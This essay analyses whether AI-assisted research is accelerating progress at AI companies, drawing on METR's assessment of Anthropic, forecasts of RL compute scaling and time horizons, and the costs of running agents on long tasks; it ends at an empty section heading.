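| Gain in researchers' productivity | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 2.6 times |

The lower rows are too optimistic if a chip shortage sets a hard limit, as in the ten-day project, and too pessimistic if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments or get the same answer from smaller ones.

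AI agents also need chips, so they compete with experiments for them. Todd estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run around ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. As such workers become more valuable, he thinks rents could rise towards an office worker's hourly wage, about $50. Rents used to fall by around 30% a year, but they rose 30% in the four months before his article. He was unsure whether the rise would last. If it does, AI assistance will speed up researchers but also make their experiments more expensive.

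Good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose one improvement to AI speeds up research by 20%. If the next improvement takes 15% more work, it arrives in 1.15/1.2, or 96%, of the time the last one took, and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes 30% more work, it takes 108% as long, and progress slows unless the company adds chips or staff. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* on METR's research site. The paper models whether the feedback could sustain the acceleration by itself.

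A company could double its pace of progress even if AI gave research a large one-time boost that later faded, so METR's finding doesn't show that the process has become self-sustaining.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to METR's summary of the data, which Mowshowitz quotes, it saw scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and RL had become, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

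METR doesn't accept payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The main public measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR says that progress on benchmarks over the past year matched the progress between October 2023 and October 2025.

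Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, but METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October. Mowshowitz says one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace, but the newer models make that hard to defend.

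Based on its evidence as a whole, METR believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though they disagree about some of the evidence.

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the simplest alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute kept growing and still contributed to progress. The finding doesn't rule out faster growth in staff or in the compute available for experiments as a cause.

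METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks is ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

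AECI measures finished models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better RL methods and how much from pretraining, which also sped up in 2026. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on whether AI-assisted research can make up for expensive RL.

METR also reviewed a private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

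### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Infobae reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, 80% of that 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the formula above, researchers would have to be about four times as productive for that to happen.

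Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview in the spring, but whether AI could help researchers that much was already in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely and have its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered a gain that large very unlikely. So if METR's 80% is right, either AI became much more useful to researchers by October or a shortage of compute holds research back less than Todd assumed. Otherwise, AI's share of the acceleration is probably smaller.

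Anthropic's staff report rapidly growing benefits. Todd gives a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and an average of 4 times for Mythos Preview. By October, according to The Indian Express, staff using the most capable internal model reported an average of around 12 times, about double their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that people answered with little effort, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

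In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for similar reasons, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions, and its own research showing that people find such gains hard to estimate. A separate survey by METR (2026) shows how much the wording can matter. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of respondents' work was only 1.4 to 2 times.

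Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the amount of code doesn't measure its quality.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as concise and as good as the old, researchers' output more than doubles in all the standard economic models he tried. As a rough illustration, suppose coding accounts for a third of the value of research and the rest doesn't speed up. A common economic formula then multiplies output by 8^(1/3), or 2. The gain is smaller if agents write longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and in the table even a doubling of researchers' output would make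 progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision. In September 2026 it reported a share of 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Anthropic's staff told METR that, for now, AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people. McCandlish similarly reads METR's findings as showing that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

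AI seems to have played a smaller role at OpenAI so far, since the company attributes only a minor part of its faster pretraining progress to automation. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Other explanations

In May, Todd considered why Anthropic's index seemed to show six months of progress in two months with Mythos. He thought the most likely explanations were that the result was a fluke, that Anthropic had caught up after lagging behind, or that it had made an unusually large jump in training compute that it couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model.

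METR found that the newer models continue the faster trend, so a fluke is unlikely. METR's confidence about training compute also makes it less likely that a compute jump explains the whole year's speed-up. Catching up is harder to rule out, because METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster than Anthropic's, the speed-up relative to normal would be 1.5 instead of 1.9.

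The timing also complicates the case that AI is driving the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began and AI assistants were much weaker than they are now. For its 80% figure, which is for October 2026, METR assumes that AI's contribution has grown since late 2025. That growth is plausible given how quickly the models improved, so AI could be driving the acceleration now even if it didn't start it.

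METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction:

| The estimate may be too low because | The estimate may be too high because |
|---|---|
| some growth rates seem to have increased again recently | causes other than AI may have contributed more |
| automating more research tasks could speed up progress further | the index favours tasks with checkable results |
| the index has sometimes risen more slowly than real-world impact | growth in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow |

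The index's bias toward checkable tasks matters especially for RL, because those tasks are also the easiest to train on. Anthropic could double its progress on them while its models improved more slowly at work such as replacing a company's invoicing software. Naam's estimates for real work are consistent with this. So is OpenAI's almost unchanged 80% horizon on its own research tasks, though that result doesn't show how Anthropic's models would have done.

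Revenue is a different test from benchmarks, since customers pay for useful work. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This also looks like an acceleration, but much of it came from Anthropic, which was growing far faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger part of the total. Total growth could slow again once Anthropic has no more customers to win from its rivals.

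McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would in the coming weeks publish its own analysis of how fast its progress is accelerating. The analysis would be most useful if it gave separate figures for RL and pretraining, though McCandlish also defended keeping the causes of the speed-up secret.

### Would faster research be enough?

Comparing the growth of RL compute before and after parity gives a rough answer. The table adds progress in methods at the old rate and at the rate that would explain METR's figure of 1.9. The assumption is that better methods help RL as much as they help the rest of training.

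| Orders of magnitude per year | RL compute | Methods | Effective RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before parity, RL growing tenfold every four months | 3.00 | 0.48 | 3.48 |
| Before parity, RL growing tenfold a year | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| After parity, methods at the old rate | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| After parity, methods at the faster rate | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

Faster research nearly doubles the growth of effective RL compute after parity, bringing it back to about 60% of the fastest early pace. If RL compute usually grew only tenfold per year before parity, faster research would more than make up for the slowdown. The last row also depends on methods improving 28-fold every year, but so far there is only about a year of evidence for anything close to that rate.

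*METR Time Horizons* predicted in early 2026 that progress would slow that year or the next, once RL made up a sizeable part of compute spending. Anthropic's progress sped up instead. This counts against the prediction only if RL already made up that much of Anthropic's compute spending, which the company hasn't disclosed. The slowdown could still come in 2027. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

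## How far do the dates move when the RL assumption changes?

The answer depends mainly on how much recent progress came from scaling up RL. If RL scaling produced half of it, a slowdown after parity would delay month-long tasks by about nine months on METR's tests and by about two years on the research work that OpenAI's staff give to agents. If RL scaling produced all of it, the delays would be about four and a half years on METR's tests and twelve years on the research work. Test results from 2026 show no clear slowdown so far.

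### A model that links time horizons to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to do longer tasks. Its model covers all the compute a company uses for training and experiments, with no separate term for RL.

They began with two trends. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and OpenAI's total compute for training and experiments had also grown at a roughly constant rate. To connect the two, they assume that the time horizon H depends only on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

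H = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. If growth is in orders of magnitude per year, it follows that

growth of H = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the number of orders of magnitude that the horizon gains for each order of magnitude of effective compute.

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and his co-authors borrow a standard formula from the economics of research, in which progress depends on the compute spent on experiments, E:

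growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

Here λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. If experiments grow quickly, the top of the fraction rises and progress speeds up. But the faster progress also makes the bottom rise sooner. The two balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Because compute is growing so fast, progress in algorithms moves most of the way to this balance within months. If a company also gives training and experiments constant shares of its compute, both grow as fast as the total, and the formula becomes

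growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

The horizon and total compute have both grown steadily, and λ and β are constants, so ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check whether ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family use almost the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of training compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

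That is only moderate support, because the data covered just two families, the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They also point out that other theories could predict a constant ε.

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year. With a slope of 0.45, the horizon then grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This matches METR's trend by construction, because the researchers derived the 3.5 from that trend. If compute grew only twofold a year, algorithms would eventually improve only 1.9-fold a year, and the horizon would double every 14 months.

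### The assumption that excludes a software loop

The formula for algorithmic progress includes experiments but no researchers, human or AI. Under this formula, much better AI researchers would not help a company improve its algorithms faster unless its compute also grew faster. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI on a fixed supply of chips and each improvement speeds up the next. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts apply only until such a feedback loop begins.

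Another version includes human researchers. If OpenAI's staff kept growing about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But this version doesn't cover a rapid increase in AI labour. METR's conclusion that AI assistance sped up Anthropic's progress, without faster growth in training compute, is hard to reconcile with the original assumption unless compute for experiments grew faster.

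### The delays it projects

To estimate future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. With those projections and an allowance for better chips, OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

| Milestone | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | about 2 years |
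| One-month tasks at 50% success | about 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | about 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. The delays would also be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. When the researchers let ε fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grew from two years to seven.

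These dates are already outdated. In May 2026, METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even with a doubling time of seven months, a 16-hour horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in spring 2028. That is about when OpenAI's compute growth was due to slow, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear. Month-long tasks at 80% success would still fall largely in the slower period.

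Horizons have also grown faster since 2024 without a matching speedup in compute growth, which a strictly proportional relationship can't explain. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months made horizons about ten times as long as they would have been on the old trend. That is equivalent to two extra years of progress, while compute costs grew no faster than before. RL is an obvious candidate for the cause because it started as a small share of those costs, so it could grow quickly without raising the total much. If RL is the cause, the forecast depends more on the growth of RL compute than on the growth of total compute.

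### Separating RL from the rest

The calculation below is an illustration and not a published forecast. Suppose the time horizon doubles g times a year, and RL scaling is responsible for a share s of those doublings. RL compute then starts to grow more slowly. Let k be its new growth rate divided by its old one, both in orders of magnitude per year. If everything else continues as before, the new rate is

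g × (1 − s + s × k)

With a doubling time of four months, g is 3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* provides a simple case for k. In it, RL compute growth falls from three orders of magnitude a year to 0.6 at parity, so k is 0.2.

If RL scaling accounts for half the doublings, it provides 1.5 a year before the slowdown and 0.3 a year afterwards. Other sources still provide 1.5, so the total falls to 1.8 a year and the horizon doubles every 6.7 months. The doubling time rises to 20 months if RL scaling accounts for all the doublings and stays at four months if it accounts for none.

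The table applies these rates to a horizon of 167 hours.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success: 16 hours in May 2026 | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 23 months (spring 2028) | 68 months (about the start of 2032) |
| METR's tests, 80% success: 3.1 hours in May 2026 | 5.75 | 23 months (spring 2028) | 38 months (mid-2029) | 115 months (late 2035) |
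| OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes in October 2026 | 9.3 | 37 months (late 2029) | 62 months (late 2031) | 186 months (spring 2042) |

The last row starts five months later than the others, so its months are not directly comparable with theirs. The starting points are also rough. The 3.1 hours, for instance, is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon is a little under a fifth of the 50% horizon, as in METR's early results. Using Ramez Naam's reading of 4 hours instead would make the dates in that row six weeks earlier at s = 0 and seven months earlier at s = 1.

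Without any RL slowdown, starting the forecast from OpenAI's research tasks instead of METR's 50% horizon makes the wait 2.7 times as long. RL's share would have to be about 80% or more to make that much difference. Forecasts could therefore differ more because of their starting horizons than because of their assumptions about RL.

### How large could RL's share be?

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares reasoning models with earlier ones on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a separate straight line for each group, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. If RL scaling caused all of the extra speed, it would account for between half and two-thirds of the current rate of improvement. The share is somewhat lower in METR's data, at about 43%, because the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

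These shares could be too high. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

These estimates could also be too low, because subtracting the old rate from the new one assumes that the older sources of progress continued at the same rate, but OpenAI's pretraining was almost flat from GPT-4 to o3.

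Toby Ord estimates that RL directly produced about 20% of the gains from reasoning models. With s = 0.2, a slowdown in RL lengthens the doubling time only from 4 to 4.8 months, because the slowdown matters less when RL's direct contribution is small. But s should probably also include at least part of the gain from longer reasoning, since models need RL to make good use of longer chains of thought.

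The other uncertain input is how fast RL compute was growing before the slowdown. The thousandfold annual rate comes from a single jump, from o1 to o3. The next table compares that rate with tenfold annual growth. It also shows what happens if RL compute later grows only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips, which grows about 2.5-fold a year.

| Annual growth of RL compute | k | Doubling time if s = 0.5 | Doubling time if s = 1 |
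|---|---|---|---|
| From 1,000-fold to 4-fold | 0.2 | 6.7 months | 20 months |
| From 1,000-fold to 2.5-fold | 0.13 | 7.1 months | 30 months |
| From 10-fold to 4-fold | 0.6 | 5 months | 6.6 months |
| From 10-fold to 2.5-fold | 0.4 | 5.7 months | 10 months |

The forecast depends on how much each tenfold increase in RL compute lengthens the horizon. Suppose RL was responsible for all three doublings a year. If RL compute was growing a thousandfold a year, each tenfold increase produced one doubling. Fourfold annual growth would then provide 0.6 doublings a year, and the horizon would take more than five and a half years to go from 16 hours to 167. If RL compute was growing only tenfold a year, each tenfold increase produced three doublings. Fourfold growth would then provide 1.8 doublings a year, and the wait would be less than two years.

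The little available evidence is closer to the lower efficiency, but it comes from the step from o3 to GPT-5, for which Ord had to guess the increase in RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that data on RL scaling is limited and that RL has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly, so long chains may be less of a financial burden than Ord fears.

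### What faster progress in methods would restore

The formula so far assumes that everything apart from RL continues at its old pace. If the other sources of progress speed up by a factor of m, the new rate is

g × ((1 − s) × m + s × k)

The horizon keeps doubling every four months if m equals (1 − s × k) / (1 − s). With k at 0.2, the required speed-up is:

| RL's share of progress | Speed-up needed in everything else |
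|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 8.2 times |

If RL accounts for half of progress, doubling the pace of everything else would more than make up for the loss, and the horizon would double every 3.6 months. If RL accounts for 90%, the horizon would double only about every 11 months with the same improvement.

Better methods can also increase the gain from each unit of RL compute. Under the previous section's growth rates for effective RL compute, k rises from 0.2 to about 0.31 if methods keep improving at the old rate, and to about 0.59 if they improve at the faster rate that would explain METR's findings at Anthropic.

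In the extreme case where RL is responsible for all the progress, the horizon would double every 13 months, or every 7 months if methods improve faster. Going from 16 hours to 167 would take 44 months at the slower pace and 23 at the faster one. Faster progress in methods would therefore cut almost two years from the wait, but methods would have to keep improving about 28-fold every year for the whole period.

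The model of Whitfill and colleagues leads to a similar requirement by a different method. With a slope of 0.45 and fourfold growth in training compute, methods would have to improve about 24-fold a year to produce a four-month doubling time. They estimate that methods improved 3.5-fold a year in the past, but the interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so we can't tell from the historical data with much confidence how unusual a 24-fold improvement would be.

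### Who predicted a slowdown, and when?

In May 2025, Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in RL compute to end within about a year and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. It also thought that if better data and algorithms had caused most of the improvement, the models could keep getting better quickly even after compute growth slowed.

In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in more specific terms, with doubling times returning fully to seven months in 2027. Going from 3.5-month to 7-month doublings halves the rate of progress. With k at 0.2, the formula above implies that RL was responsible for about 60% of progress before the slowdown. The author also thought AI might speed up research enough to prevent the slowdown.

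In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord forecast a later slowdown. He wrote in February that he expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, because companies had already been able to afford a run ten times larger than usual with GPT-4.5. Those two steps would take eight months if RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, and two years if it grew tenfold a year.

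RL's rapid growth could also end before parity. Ord argues that a company should divide its compute among uses in proportion to how much doubling each one improves its models. He suggests a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1 to 2 for pretraining, RL and inference. A company that followed this ratio would stop favouring RL once RL compute reached a third of pretraining compute. At tenfold annual growth, this would happen about six months before parity.

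Ord thinks compute scaling as a whole, including RL, pretraining and inference, will become roughly half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020. When the commenter Ben West asked whether each generation would then gain half as much as the last, Ord replied that the slowdown would be less regular than that and hard to describe in detail. He doesn't rule out a new way of using compute that would restore the old pace, as RL did when pretraining stalled.

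The forecast is also hard to test with benchmarks. METR's time horizons don't account for cost, so they could keep rising while companies spend more on each attempt. Ord also expects benchmarks to overstate RL's gains. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that a continued rise on METR's chart in 2027 wouldn't clearly refute him. A better test would be the cost of completing tasks of a fixed length, or success on work the models weren't trained to do.

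### Do the 2026 results show it?

One test starts with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the slowdown had already begun by then, the formula gives these horizons for September:

| RL's share of progress | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no effect) | 40 hours |
| 50% | 25 hours |
| 100% | 15 hours |

The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, fits the first row, but the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that any of the three rows could be right.

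The 80% horizon initially looked more like a slowdown than the 50% horizon did. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a commenter saw rapid improvement while companies were scaling up RL, then a return to the earlier, slower trend after o3. Opus 4.6 was roughly on that slower trend. Another commenter reported that some METR staff suspected noise had inflated the 50% estimates for recent models, which would explain why the 50% horizon kept rising so quickly.

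The strength of this evidence depends on METR's change of tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes on the old set in August 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes on the new set six months later. Without adjusting for the change, that is a doubling every four months. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was 55% higher on the new tasks. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, it would have been 39 minutes, and the doubling time would be seven months, as the commenter suggested.

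Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was well above the trend. A doubling every four months would have taken Opus 4.6's 70 minutes to only about 100 minutes in the two months between the models, but Naam puts Mythos at 4 hours. It still probably fell short of Todd's forecast in the spring, which was around 6 hours, based on the model's score on Anthropic's capabilities index. Todd had called this a key number to watch. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that the 80% horizon had doubled every three or four months since 2024, but notes that growth might have slowed for the latest models.

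OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October 2026, which would match an RL share of around a quarter. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly. At that rate it would take almost two years to double, close to the 20 months that the formula gives for an RL share of 100%. The 80% estimate is too rough to be strong evidence, but if a slowdown has begun, it could plausibly appear first in reliability on real work.

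Growth in Anthropic's capabilities index has nearly doubled, which is evidence in the opposite direction. It counts more against *METR Time Horizons* than against Ord, who expected the main effect later.

### Which explanations survive?

METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

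Anthropic might instead have moved compute from other uses into RL without changing how fast its total compute grew. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it data on training compute in each area and on progress in RL. METR could probably see whether such a shift took place, but the public version of its report doesn't include this. If RL was still well below parity in 2026, it could have kept growing without taking much compute from other uses, and the slowdown is still to come.

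The recovery in pretraining since early 2026 could also have hidden a slowdown in RL. Ord had expected companies to return to pretraining once RL became expensive. Progress from pretraining may not last either, because larger runs draw on the same limited budget.

Of the possible explanations, better methods would allow progress to continue longest. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic credited human research for the gains in Mythos that it could identify but gave no details. This is compatible with METR's view that AI assistance was the main cause by October, since AI assistants improved a great deal in between.

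Todd also raised the possibility in the spring that models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that work on tasks of any length. An agent that can manage several weeks of work might then need little extra training to manage several months, and horizons could keep accelerating even if RL compute grew slowly. Todd thought other explanations were more likely. A commenter on his article also doubted this one, arguing that a junior developer who does well on multi-week features still can't plan and lead a large project that takes years.

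The dates depend on which explanation is right. If better methods or general skills are driving progress, and continue to, the dates for s = 0 are the best guide, though they could be too late. If instead companies hadn't reached parity by late 2026, the slowdown will affect only the doublings left when it begins. The table below assumes it begins in July 2027, with k again at 0.2.

| Starting point | No slowdown | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
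|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success | mid-2027 | mid-2027 | mid-2027 |
| METR's tests, 80% success | spring 2028 | autumn 2028 | spring 2031 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks, 80% success | late 2029 | mid-2031 | spring 2039 |

A slowdown in mid-2027 would come too late to change when AI systems reach 50% success on month-long tasks in METR's tests. It could still delay success on tasks of that length by years in OpenAI's research work, where most of the progress has yet to happen.

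## How long from capability to wide use?

The dates in the previous section are for when AI systems can complete month-long tasks. Organisations will then need more time to hand such work over. Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that this delay will be under ten years for half of all knowledge-work jobs, while others expect it to take decades. The delay depends heavily on the cost of completing a task, including failed attempts and checking. If RL improves models mainly by letting them reason for longer, as Toby Ord argues, the first systems that can do long tasks may be too expensive to use for most of those tasks.

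### How much long work do companies delegate now?

The ideal measure of wide deployment would be the share of organisations that routinely give AI systems jobs that would take a skilled person a week or more, and use the results without redoing most of the work. The available surveys use broader definitions, which count both an accountant who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day about new invoicing software and a company that gives an agent the whole invoicing software project.

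The consultancy McKinsey comes closest with its survey of 1,719 people in May and June, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one part of the business. In the table, "scaling" means that an organisation has got past experiments and pilot projects.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
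| Scaling AI across the organisation (among those using AI) | 38% | 44% |
| Scaling agents in at least one business function, revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents in at least one business function, smaller organisations | about 22% | 22% |
| Crediting AI with some effect on operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

Among respondents, 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots, while about 20% said it was scaling agents and a similar share said it was scaling coding agents. In any single business function, at most about 12% of organisations were scaling agents.

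McKinsey defines an agent as a system that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself. This definition covers both five minutes of sorting emails and a month of software development. The share of companies that delegate month-long projects to agents is probably far below any figure in the table.

The flat profit figure is surprising because 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. METR has found that people tend to misjudge such gains. But even a real saving of an hour a day won't raise profits if the company neither sells more nor spends less. Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and also called its value significant.

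Managers are also poor at predicting how quickly AI will change their own organisations. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. The share expecting a reduction still rose to 39% in 2026.

Revenue growth suggests much faster adoption. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and in the first three months of 2026 Anthropic's grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd thought this pace couldn't last because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers. Anthropic has since expanded quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

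Customers find the products useful, but the revenue totals combine chat subscriptions, short coding jobs and longer delegated work. Revenue also rises when an agent uses more tokens for the same job. Michael Chui of McKinsey says that token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen.

Very little public data shows how long companies leave agents to run. OpenAI reports that in simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The better agent finished sooner, so running time would be a misleading measure of how much work people delegate.

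Consumers have been slower to delegate tasks to AI than to chat with it. An opinion piece in Observer says that agentic web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users, and that a trial of OpenAI's Instant Checkout with Walmart had disappointing results. Walmart did better with a chatbot in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried.

### What does it cost to run an agent on a long task?

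In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compares agents with people by hourly cost. He divides the cost of running an agent on a task by the hours the task would take a person. If the agent costs $40 to run and the task would take a person four hours, the agent's hourly cost is $10, however quickly it finishes.

He took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon rises with spending. At first, extra spending raises the time horizon a lot. The curve then flattens, so tasks near a model's limit cost far more per hour.

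| | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

At $120 an hour, GPT-5 costs $240 for a two-hour task, the same as the engineer, but it fails about half the time. If the employer retries after each failure and every attempt has the same chance of success, each completed task costs about $480 on average.

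Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. If that continues, he argues, real use will fall further behind METR's trend, because each new record will cost too much to be practical. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models, and Ord compared models with each other without plotting costs against release dates.

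There is also a technical reason why long tasks are expensive. An agent works in turns. It reads the history of the task, takes an action, and adds the result to the history. *The Harness Effect* (2026), a paper on the software that runs agents, gives the cost of a task with k turns as

C = Σ (p_in × T_in + p_out × T_out)

where the sum runs over the turns, T_in and T_out are the tokens the model reads and writes in each turn, and p_in and p_out are their prices. Because the model rereads the history every time, agents can read about 100 tokens for every one they write.

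Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, and the agent rereads the whole history every turn. After 100 turns, it has read about 5 million tokens in total. After 1,000 turns, it has read about 500 million, so ten times as many turns cost almost 100 times as much to read. Providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for text that the model has recently processed and stored. Summarising the history can keep its length roughly constant, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

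Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agents on 500 coding problems and found that token use varied widely between problems, and between repeated attempts at the same one. A manager approving the invoicing project would therefore struggle to budget for it. Agentic coding tasks also used, on average, 3,500 times as many tokens as questions that a model answers in a single round of reasoning.

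### Will the cost come down?

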